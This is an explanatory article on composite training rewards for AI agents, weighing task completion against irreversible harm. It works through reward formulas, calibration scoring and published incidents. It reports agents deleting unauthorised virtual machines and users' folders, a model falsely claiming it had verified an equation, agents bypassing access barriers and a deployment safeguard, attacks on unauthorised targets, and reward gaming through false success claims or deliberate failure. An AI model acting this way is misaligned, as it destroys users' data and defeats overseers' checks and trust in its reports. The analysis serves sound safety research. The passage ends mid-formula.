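# Composite rewards for AI agents: task completion weighed against irreversible harm

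## What a composite reward is and what each part is for

A composite reward is a training score that combines several separately measured terms. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. For an AI agent, a program that acts on files, websites or other software instead of only answering questions, the simplest score is 1 for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one. This score ignores everything else that happened, so an agent that tidies a folder but destroys someone's only copy of a thesis earns the same 1 as an agent that tidies it carefully. A composite reward adds terms for some of what the task score omits: whether the agent predicted outcomes accurately, kept future options open, and avoided a defined class of catastrophic actions.

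### The disk-space example

In a hypothetical example of the trade-offs, a user asks an agent to free disk space by clearing a directory, and the agent can respond in four ways.

| Course of action | Chance of freeing the space | Chance of destroying the only copy of needed data |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Back up first, then delete | 0.90 | 0 |
| Ask the owner | 0.70 | 0 |
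| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The safer courses succeed less often because a backup can run out of room and an owner may not answer. If the reward counts only freed space, deleting at once ranks first with an average of 0.95 points, and the 2% chance of a loss doesn't affect the ranking. If the reward also counts the loss, the ranking depends on how designers measure the loss and how heavily they weigh it.

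### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The state is the situation at a given moment, including the contents of the directory, the free space, and the user's request. An action is anything the agent can do in that state, and the policy is the rule it uses to pick one. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the next state as the old text with the new token added to the end.

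*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides an agent's actions into text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and tool actions, which look something up or change something. It also models the agent as seeing only part of the state. So the disk-space agent can do damage only through a tool, and it can read the file names in the directory without knowing whether another copy of a file exists elsewhere.

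The reward is the number attached to an action in a state. The return adds up the rewards from a whole run, shrinking each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore gives an agent a reason to finish sooner. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, language-model developers commonly set γ to 1 because their runs have a finite length. Zhang and colleagues, however, keep it below 1 in their formal model of tool-using agents.

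The choice of γ affects harm as well as speed. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps after a mistake counts for only 37% of its size. If the owner discovers a loss a month after the run ends, such as a missing file, the return doesn't include it at all, whatever the value of γ. To include it, the designer has to measure the loss, or the risk of it, before the run ends.

### Group-relative training in one step

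A training algorithm uses rewards to update the policy. Many developers of language-model agents now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. PPO, the usual algorithm until then, needed a second model about the same size as the policy to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead samples several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average.

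Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the disk-space task, and the reward is 1 for freed space and 0 otherwise:

- Attempt A deletes at once and loses nothing of value.
- Attempt B deletes at once and destroys the only copy of a needed file.
- Attempt C makes a backup, then deletes.
- Attempt D asks the owner, gets no reply and frees nothing.

The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.75. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.25 for A, B and C and −0.75 for D. The squares of these differences average 0.1875, so the group's standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Dividing the differences by 0.433 gives advantages of +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. The update makes the tokens in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, so this step of training pushes the agent towards the deletion that destroyed the file and away from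 asking the owner.

*DeepSeekMath* gave every token in an attempt the same advantage when the reward came only at the end. In attempt B, the harmless command that listed the directory and the command that wiped the file would therefore get the same credit.

The exact figures depend on a convention, as Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) point out in *OR Else*. The calculation above and later ones for the disk-space agent divide the sum of squares by the group size, 4. Dividing by 3, the default in many statistics packages, would give a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +0.5 and −1.5.

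According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods use, because an advantage only compares an attempt with others at the same task. Group sizes still vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, while Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, used four to train agents for safer tool use. They also point out that when every attempt in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

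### The four terms

A composite reward changes the number that goes into this calculation. Its general form is

R = wT·T + wC·C + wO·O − wK·K

where T is the task term, C the calibration term, O the option term and K the catastrophe term. Each w is a weight, the number that sets how much one term counts against the others. This is shorthand for setting different systems side by side, not a standard notation in the field, and real systems often use only some of the terms.

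The task term pays for completing the assigned task. Without it, an agent could earn a spotless record by never starting work.

The calibration term rewards an agent for stating probabilities that match how often events actually occur. It is meant to discourage confident guessing, such as putting the risk of losing data at one in ten thousand when the true risk is one in fifty.

The option term adds reward for keeping future states or goals attainable, or subtracts reward for losing them. It is meant to cover damage that nobody thought to list in advance, such as deleting data and so ruling out a use that the owner had not yet planned.

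The catastrophe term subtracts reward for actions or outcomes that the designers have declared unacceptable. It should stop a long series of small gains on the task from outweighing a rare disaster.

The effect on training is visible in the same four attempts. Suppose the task weight is 1, the catastrophe weight is 2, the other terms are left out, and K is 1 when the agent destroys the only copy. Attempt B's reward then falls from 1 to −1. The advantages become +0.90 for A and C, −1.51 for B and −0.30 for D, so the update now makes the destructive attempt less likely.

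It still rewards attempt A, though, which made the same choice as B but had better luck. Such luck is normal. If all four attempts delete immediately, each with a 2% risk, about 92% of such groups contain no loss, and the catastrophe term contributes nothing to them. Even a designer who worries only about catastrophe therefore has good reason to want the calibration and option terms. Whether or not a loss occurs, the forecast on each attempt can be right or wrong, and an attempt with a backup leaves more options open than one without.

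Some direct evidence also supports the calibration term. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) observes that a plain right-or-wrong reward does not penalise guessing, and that training on it often makes a model's stated confidence less accurate. The paper adds a Brier score to the reward, which measures the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. This improved calibration substantially across several question-answering datasets while accuracy stayed high. Answering questions is less risky than deleting files, so the result supports the term but doesn't settle how well it works for agents.

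Published agent rewards tend to include only some parts of a composite reward. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent on household tasks in a text world with a reward of 0.5 for choosing the matching action, 0.2 for correct formatting and 0.3 for calibration. This covers the task and calibration but includes no term for preserving options or avoiding catastrophe.

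*CrossEnv* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, combines a task term with a penalty for broken constraints. Its reward adds 0.85 times the increase in the share of task checks passed and subtracts 0.20 times the increase in the share of constraints violated. It also deducts 0.01 per invalid action and adds up to 0.15 in completion bonuses. An agent that goes from passing no checks to passing all of them, while breaking every constraint, still earns 0.65 before those deductions and bonuses. A penalty of that size discourages sloppiness but is hard to consider a catastrophe term.

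Agarwal and colleagues' reward adds an alignment score from 0 to 3 to a format score from 0 to 2 and subtracts a penalty for long-winded turns. A language model determines the alignment score by comparing pairs of attempts and picking the safer and more appropriate one. The trade-off between usefulness and harm is harder to see here because both go into that one judgment, with no separate weight for each.

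A designer also doesn't have to add the terms up. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes a search agent that learned to exploit the plain sum of its five-part reward. Verma's remedy was to gate the reward on a correct answer.

### Side effects, irreversible actions and catastrophes

A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with the means of recovery available in that state. A catastrophe is an action or outcome in a class that the designers have ruled out. People use these terms interchangeably in everyday speech, but a reward that does not distinguish between them will penalise the wrong things.

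*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes side effects from irreversible actions with two examples. An agent that breaks a vase on the shortest path across a room causes an irreversible side effect, since a slightly longer path would have spared the vase. Breaking eggs is also irreversible, but an agent has to do it to make an omelette, so a flat ban on irreversible change would forbid the omelette even when the user wants one. Sending an email that the user asked for is similar, since it can't be unsent but does no harm.

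Undoing a reversible action can take a lot of work. Scrambling the settings on a thousand office computers is reversible if someone kept the old settings, but restoring them may take a technician a week. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, separate reversibility from severity for this reason. They write that an action may already have done serious harm even when someone can make up for it afterwards.

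Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the circumstances, not just the command. Deleting a file is reversible only while a good backup exists. No backup helps once an outsider has read a secret. Even reading something can remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) uses small test worlds in which reading a certain record removes a change the agent will need later, and nothing within the episode can restore it.

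Some side effects are trivial. *EnvOpt* (2026), a method for repairing training environments, includes a task similar to the disk-space example, in which the agent must archive each named source before deleting it and leave everything else alone. The first automatic checker could pass a run that had also created an extra archive. The extra file was easy to delete, but the task had explicitly forbidden such side effects, and the checker missed it until a revision compared the complete final filesystem with the expected one.

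An outcome counts as a catastrophe if the designers classify it as one. They might include giving a stranger administrator rights, even though someone could revoke the rights later. In the disk-space example, destroying the only copy of needed data falls under all three headings: the task did not require it, nobody can undo it, and the designers have declared it unacceptable. Permanently deleting a gigabyte of worthless temporary files is also irreversible, but it is what the user wanted.

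### From vases to filesystems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists negative side effects among five practical research problems. Its example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. The paper argues that a designer can penalise broken vases but cannot list every fragile thing in a building, and that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest. It suggests a general penalty for changing the environment, but notes that the simplest version, which penalises distance from the starting state, would give the robot a reason to resist changes made by people or by nature.

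Krakovna and colleagues then tested such penalties in small simulated grid worlds, where an agent had to get past a box or deal with a vase on a conveyor belt. They subtracted a weighted impact penalty from the task reward and compared variants of it. They presented the grids as a proof of concept. A program can list every state of such a world, which nobody can do for an office network. Later work looked for signals that do not need the full list. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Grinsztajn and colleagues showing that an agent can learn which actions are reversible from the order in which observations normally occur.

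A language-model agent with a command line can do in one step the real damage that grid agents could only simulate. By 2024, Ruan and colleagues had found such agents taking risky, irreversible actions with tools. Users have since seen the same behaviour on their own machines. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and 40% of the cases with known recoverability ended in permanent loss.

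## Scoring task completion, and the harm its pressure causes

Designers need a way to tell whether a task is complete before they can weigh completion against harm. This looks easy for the disk-space agent, because a program can compare the free space before and after, but a task such as moving a database between servers has no single number to check. Developers use checks of the final state, tests that the agent cannot see, partial credit, judge models and the agent's own report, often in combination. Any of these can reward something other than a finished task.

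### Checking the result

A final-state check examines the result of an agent's work, regardless of how the agent produced it. *CrossEnv* uses such checks for tasks that span several simulated services, such as booking a restaurant that fits a flight's arrival time. Its developers run a reference solution, record what changed, and turn the record into pass-or-fail rules. The task is complete only if every rule passes. They also construct wrong outcomes, with a step missing or a value altered, to see whether the rules reject them. A task stays in the training set only if the reference solution passes again from a fresh start and an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts.

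One of their results shows why outcomes are a better measure than activity. Partway through training, their 8-billion-parameter model ran more of the required tools than before but passed fewer final-state checks. A reward based on tool calls would have increased despite this decline.

Final-state checks cover only what someone thought to check. If no rule mentions a colleague's folder, an agent can empty it and still pass. These checks also miss what the agent does along the way. If it reads a secret and passes it on, the files don't change, so only a penalty on the agent's actions would catch the leak.

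Hidden tests address a different problem. An agent that can read or edit its tests can pass them without doing the work. *Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for command-line work and counts an attempt as a success only if it passes every check in a protected test program, whatever the agent claims. In some training tasks, the agent reconstructs scientific programs, and hidden checks then test the reconstruction.

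### How partial credit pays for failure

An all-or-nothing test gives an agent little to learn from when tasks are hard. Before training, Yang and colleagues' model completed none of the 46 tasks in a benchmark of long command-line jobs, so a reward for completion alone would have been zero every time. But the model scored 0.21 on the benchmark's measure of partial progress, and a reward based on that kind of progress can be higher for better failed attempts.

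Yang and colleagues therefore began with partial credit. They counted the checks that an attempt passed, P, and divided by a number D fixed for each family of tasks:

R = P / D

D is the 90th percentile of the number of checks per task in that family. The formula has no bonus for finishing and no upper limit. If D is 20, a failed attempt that passes 24 of a task's 25 checks earns 1.2, while a complete success on a task with 12 checks earns 0.6.

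Yang and colleagues audited 4,352 attempts and found that failures had received 50.09% of all the reward. Of the failed attempts, 158 scored 1 or more, and 48 had passed every scenario check that ran but failed the final gate. When nearly every attempt in a batch fails, nearly all the partial credit has to go to failures, and the agent may have nothing else to learn from, so a large share going to failures is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem later, when the agent is able to finish the task but can still get a high reward for stopping short.

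Their replacement keeps partial credit but limits it:

R = S + P / (P + D′)

S is 1 if the attempt passes the whole test program and 0 otherwise, and D′ is an adjusted version of D. The fraction is always below 1, so every failure scores less than every success. With D′ also at 20, the failed attempt above gets 24/44, or 0.55, and the small success gets 1 + 12/32, or 1.38. Rescoring existing attempts with the new formula cut the failures' share of the reward to 28.72%. The attempts were the same, so the lower share is not evidence of better behaviour. Neither formula has a term for damage, so damage affects the score only if one of the checks covers it.

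### The CrossEnv reward, worked through

*CrossEnv* does subtract something for damage. Its full reward, paid at the end of an attempt, is

R = 0.85·(P₁ − P₀) − 0.20·(V₁ − V₀) − 0.01·n + 0.10·F + 0.05·F·D·e

P is the weighted share of task checks passed, V is the weighted share of invariants (constraints) broken, and n is the number of invalid actions. 0 and 1 mark the start and the end. The rest of the formula sets the bonuses. F is 1 if all "execution checks" pass and the final answer is valid, and D is 1 if the agent followed the procedure for discovering its tools. The efficiency score e falls from 1 to 0 as the attempt takes more turns. For tasks with two services, e is 1 up to 18 turns and 0 at 32.

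Suppose the disk-space task used this format, with ten equally weighted invariants, one of which protects the only copy of a needed file. A careful agent backs up the data, frees the space and finishes in 25 turns, which gives an e of 0.5. A reckless agent deletes data immediately, destroying that file, and finishes in 18 turns. Neither takes an invalid action, and both follow the discovery procedure. The paper does not specify whether the execution checks used to compute F include the invariants, so the reckless attempt has two possible scores.

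| Attempt | Progress | Broken invariants | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success, 25 turns | 0.85 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.975 |
| Rule-breaking success, 18 turns, bonuses paid | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Rule-breaking success, 18 turns, bonuses withheld | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Careful attempt that passes half the task checks | 0.425 | 0 | 0 | 0.425 |

If the bonuses don't depend on the invariants, the agent that destroyed the file scores higher than the clean attempt, because saving seven turns adds 0.025 and destroying the file subtracts 0.02. If the bonuses do depend on the invariants, the clean attempt scores 0.145 higher, but 0.125 of that comes from the bonuses and only 0.02 from the penalty. In both cases, the reckless success scores roughly twice as much as a careful attempt that got halfway.

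The penalty also shrinks as the list of rules grows. Breaking one of two equally weighted invariants lowers the reward by 0.10, but breaking one of ten lowers it by only 0.02, so a designer who adds rules to be thorough weakens the penalty for breaking each one. Uneven weights would help, but even an invariant that carried all the weight could lower the reward by no more than 0.20. These numbers are reasonable for CrossEnv, whose reward is meant to teach coordination between simulated services, where a reset restores everything. If the same numbers were used to train an agent that works on real files, the agent would gain by breaking a rule whenever doing so raised the rest of its reward by more than the penalty.

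### Judge models and the agent's own word

Some results resist a mechanical check, such as whether a message to the owner explains clearly what the agent deleted. Developers then often ask another language model to grade the attempt. One benchmark that the CrossEnv developers used, Claw-Eval, involves a judge model and combines its grades in this way:

score = safety × (0.8·completion + 0.2·robustness)

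A score of at least 0.75 counted as a success. An attempt with full marks for completion and robustness but only 0.5 for safety scores 0.5 and fails. CrossEnv's own sum lets an agent make up for unsafe conduct with more progress. Multiplying by the safety grade prevents this, but only to the extent that the grade is accurate.

What the agent writes can also mislead a judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a new family of models, describes how the largest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, edited an internal research draft to state falsely that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged it, the model found that its script just assigned the known target value instead of computing it. A judge reading only the draft would have had no reason to object, and the script would have passed a test comparing its output with the target.

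Rewarding an agent based on its own report is worse still. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) explains this with a simple economic model. The agent chooses how much effort to make, which reduces its payoff, and then claims success or failure. If nobody verifies the outcome, claiming success earns a bonus and admitting failure earns nothing. The reward depends only on the claim, not on the outcome or the effort, so for any bonus above zero the agent does best by claiming success, whatever happened.

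Occasional checks restore only part of the incentive to do the work. Suppose the bonus is 1 and the designer verifies one run in ten, withholding the bonus if the claim is false. A false "done" then earns 0.9 on average and a true one earns 1, so doing the work adds only 0.1 to the average reward. Su derives this result from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of trained agents. In a simulation in the same paper, a scheme of verification and earned resources cut the rate of gaming from 0.333 to 0.115, but the simulated agents were built to respond to incentives.

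Real models do report work that they haven't done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks chosen as likely to draw out false claims about completed actions, available tools or verification. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. This doesn't establish that rewards for self-reports caused the false claims, but it does make an agent's own report of completion a poor basis for the task term.

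### GPT-5.6 and the wrong virtual machines

All these measures reward finishing, or appearing to finish. The best-documented example of an agent doing damage while trying to finish comes from the same GPT-5.6 card, which OpenAI first published on 26 June 2026. A user at OpenAI had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

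Asking which machines the user meant would have taken one message. If the task score had counted cleaned-up machines regardless of which ones they were, the agent would have received full marks.

OpenAI tells this story in its discussion of severity 3. On its scale of 0 to 4, level 3 covers misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had seen none from this model.

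The company compared Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by simulating a deployment. It took the openings of real internal coding sessions, had each model continue from the same point, and used a third model to imitate the tools' replies. A monitor then graded each continuation. Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its real use inside OpenAI showed a similar increase. The company described the absolute rates as low.

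OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding work to overeagerness to complete the task and an overly permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase. It also observed that the effects could be stronger when the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, emphasised persistence.

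That last observation is the closest the card comes to a test of pressure, since it concerns one model under different instructions. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence that the task reward is the cause, because the two models differ in many ways. Still, that explanation fits what one would expect from training that measures completion well and everything else poorly.

Later tests found similar behaviour. In one, OpenAI put agents in workplace settings just after they had run into a barrier, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, OpenAI gave agents some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI ran both tests without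 its usual safeguards, and they mostly show agents exceeding their permissions when the permitted route is blocked, rather than causing destruction.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the second half of OpenAI's explanation more directly, though perhaps not intentionally. It gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real one. The drop still suggests that much of the overstepping depended on gaps in the instructions, the same problem that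 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates with its vase example.

Pressure probably doesn't explain all of the harm. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for its Mythos Preview model, describes experiments that altered the model's internal activity. Strengthening patterns associated with peaceful or relaxed states reduced deliberation and increased destructive behaviour, while strengthening patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. If the summary is accurate, a calm agent can also do damage through carelessness, so a reward would have to encourage checking as well as restraint.

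### Lost files and databases

In July 2026, developers publicly complained that GPT-5.6 had irreversibly deleted their files. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of such cases. In the common pattern OpenAI described, the user had switched on Full Access Mode, which lets the model work without a sandbox to limit what its commands can reach. The model tried to change HOME, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory. It then accidentally deleted the entire personal folder.

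OpenAI called this an honest mistake and said it was extremely rare but should not happen even in unprotected mode. The company promised additional safeguards and changed its documentation to steer users towards safer permission settings. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, also mentions the deletion of entire operational databases. Its summary is AI-generated, so it is more useful for finding the developers' accounts than for confirming them.

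The two kinds of incident call for different remedies. With the virtual machines, the agent went ahead even though it knew the names did not match. A penalty for exceeding the user's authority could discourage that choice. With the personal folder, by OpenAI's account, the agent was wrong about what its command would do. A penalty works less directly on such an error, because an agent that expects no harm has no reason to stop. That agent would need a better estimate of the risk, or a backup.

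Neither kind of report can be used to estimate how often deletions occur, because people complain when they lose a database but not when their agent deletes the right files. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered have the same limitation.

### Training agents not to destroy data

OpenAI had been working on the problem before GPT-5.6. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" can hide dangerous operations. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. A model that finds an unexpected change in a file may revert it to complete its own work, erasing the user's version.

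To address this, OpenAI built the situation into reinforcement learning. It added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and it rewarded the agent for not reverting them. In a composite reward, this is a separately measured term for leaving someone else's work alone, and it covers only one kind of harm.

The company then created a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. Four successive Codex models scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76. Each model improved on the last, but GPT-5.2-Codex, whose training the addendum describes, gained only 0.01. OpenAI also doesn't compare it with a copy that lacked the training, so the scores can't show how much of the improvement the training produced.

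Earlier models ran with extra instructions urging caution. OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data without needing such instructions, while also making them more autonomous. The full version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, includes results for a test that places users' changes and data in the agent's way.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
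|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Terra and Luna are smaller, cheaper models. The second column matters because an agent can get a perfect score in the first by doing nothing. If both columns come from the same runs, Sol left the data alone but failed to complete the task correctly in 39% of them. It overwrote something in 17% of runs. The test is adversarial, and ordinary work would produce fewer conflicts.

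Sol's avoidance score is slightly lower than its predecessor's. The difference might reflect the model, the loss of the cautionary instructions, or both. The scores also shouldn't be combined with the earlier Codex figures into one trend, because OpenAI changed its use of prompts between them and its tests change over time.

More importantly, the test only measures whether an agent preserves planted changes in its workspace, a situation that closely resembles the one in which OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex. It doesn't measure whether an agent asks before substituting one virtual machine for another, or whether it correctly identifies where a variable points. An agent could therefore score 0.83 and still cause both of the incidents above. The score also doesn't distinguish between losing a few lines that the user can retype and losing a month's work.

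Some protection doesn't depend on training. OpenAI says that Codex, when run on a user's own computer, by default executes commands in a sandbox that confines edits to the current workspace. The July deletions that the company acknowledged happened without that sandbox.

### Wider tests and lower rates

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested a broader range of damage. It placed agents in realistic workplace applications, including email, project management and sales software. The agents faced ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. The overall rate of unintended outcomes, including unauthorised purchases and leaked data, fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra.

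OpenAI repeated the test with a confirmation policy, which told the agent when it must stop and get the user's approval. The older model, Sol, then had a destructive action rate of 0.0%, which the newer model, Astra, had achieved without the policy. Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes fell to 8.0%, while Astra's barely changed, to 3.0%.

An agent with a measured failure rate of 0.0% may still fail sometimes. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. After 500 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.6%, which is high for an agent that often deletes things. The results also count only unintended outcomes, so an agent that asked for permission before every click would score very well, even though users would soon stop using it.

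Simulated deployment provides a larger sample of more ordinary work. Across 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, against 73 of Sol's (0.135%). These flags cover all serious misbehaviour, not just deletion. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, flags for searching for credentials were more common with Astra than with Sol. In one flagged case, Astra met a safeguard that allowed deployments only from the main branch, and it edited the deployment script to exempt the job it had been given.

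Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, though a model can suspect one without saying so in its reasoning.

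## Rewarding accurate predictions of outcomes

According to OpenAI, the coding agents that erased users' personal folders in July 2026 were wrong about what their commands would do. The calibration term targets errors like this by scoring forecasts the agent makes before it acts.

In the disk-space task, the agent could predict its own chance of success in freeing the space, which is the usual choice in published work. It could instead predict the next observation, such as how much free space the system will report after a command, although agents rewarded for this can collapse during training. It could also predict how hard an action would be to undo, or the chance that a directory holds the only copy of something.

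Success is a popular prediction target because the task term already requires checking whether the attempt worked, so no extra labeling is needed. A lost file is harder to label, since the owner may not notice for a month. But a forecast of success can't replace a forecast of loss. If an agent gives itself a 95% chance of freeing the disk space and succeeds 95% of the time, its forecasts of success are perfectly calibrated, yet the owner can't learn from them that the agent also has a 2% chance of destroying needed data.

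### Scores that reward honest forecasts

Let q be the stated probability, and let a be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In these symbols, the Brier score is

Brier = (q − a)²

Lower is better, so a reward subtracts it. If the event's true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecast q appears only in the first term on the right, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A forecaster who knows p therefore does best by reporting it, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

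Small changes to the penalty can destroy this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference |q − a|, its expected value would be p + q(1 − 2p). When p is below 1/2, this is lowest at q = 0, so an agent facing a 2% risk of losing data would learn to report no risk.

The log score is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while an agent that assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity.

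The Brier and log scores differ greatly in how they treat rare disasters. Suppose the risk of losing data is one in fifty, but the agent reports one in ten thousand. On average, the Brier score penalizes this report by 0.0004 more than an honest one, while the log score penalizes it by 0.086 more, over 200 times as much. A Brier term therefore gives an agent little reason to distinguish a small risk from a negligible one. A designer could raise the term's weight or switch to the log score, but either change can teach an agent to fail on purpose.

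Researchers often summarise a set of forecasts with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. An agent that forecasts a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and succeeds on 50 has an ECE of 0.20.

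Forecasts can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If an agent succeeds on a fifth of its tasks and forecasts a 20% chance of success every time, its ECE is 0, but its forecasts can't help anyone decide which attempt to stop. Researchers also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

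### Why accuracy and calibration can pull together

The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), asks a model for an answer and then for the probability q that the answer is correct. The reward is

R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0.

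This might seem to invite deliberate mistakes, since a model can predict those perfectly. It doesn't, because of how the two terms combine. With honest reporting, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the model's answer is right. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability accurately.

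The paper tested this by giving a 7-billion-parameter model questions that require several facts and removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Training only on correctness gave 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. On mathematics, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy.

The results were weaker on unfamiliar material. Across six other datasets, training on correctness alone raised the ECE from the untrained model's 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR lowered it to 0.21, still a large error. Most of RLCR's improvement came from the reward. When the researchers simply told the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on the original questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

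### How the log score breaks the link

Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score changes the expected reward under honest reporting to

p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is 0 when failure is certain, falls to −0.31 when the chance of success is about 27%, and rises above 0 again only when that chance exceeds about 65%. A model with an even chance of being right would therefore score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

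A larger task weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because near p = 0 the log penalty grows faster than any fixed bonus for correctness. At a task weight of 10, certain failure scores higher only when the chance of success is below about 1 in 8,000, which few designers would worry about.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* shows the failure in a small game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to guess the next one. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 if it was really unsure. With the log score, it learned to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question and ended with an ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

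The same log reward didn't cause a collapse on the paper's ordinary questions, where accuracy was 59.5%. The game combined high uncertainty with an explicit way out. Agents often face both, since they may be unlikely to succeed at a hard task and can nearly always give up.

### When the calibration term weighs too much

The Brier score has the same problem if its weight is high enough. With a task weight of 1 and a calibration weight of w, the expected reward under honest reporting is

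p − w·p(1 − p) = p(1 − w + wp)

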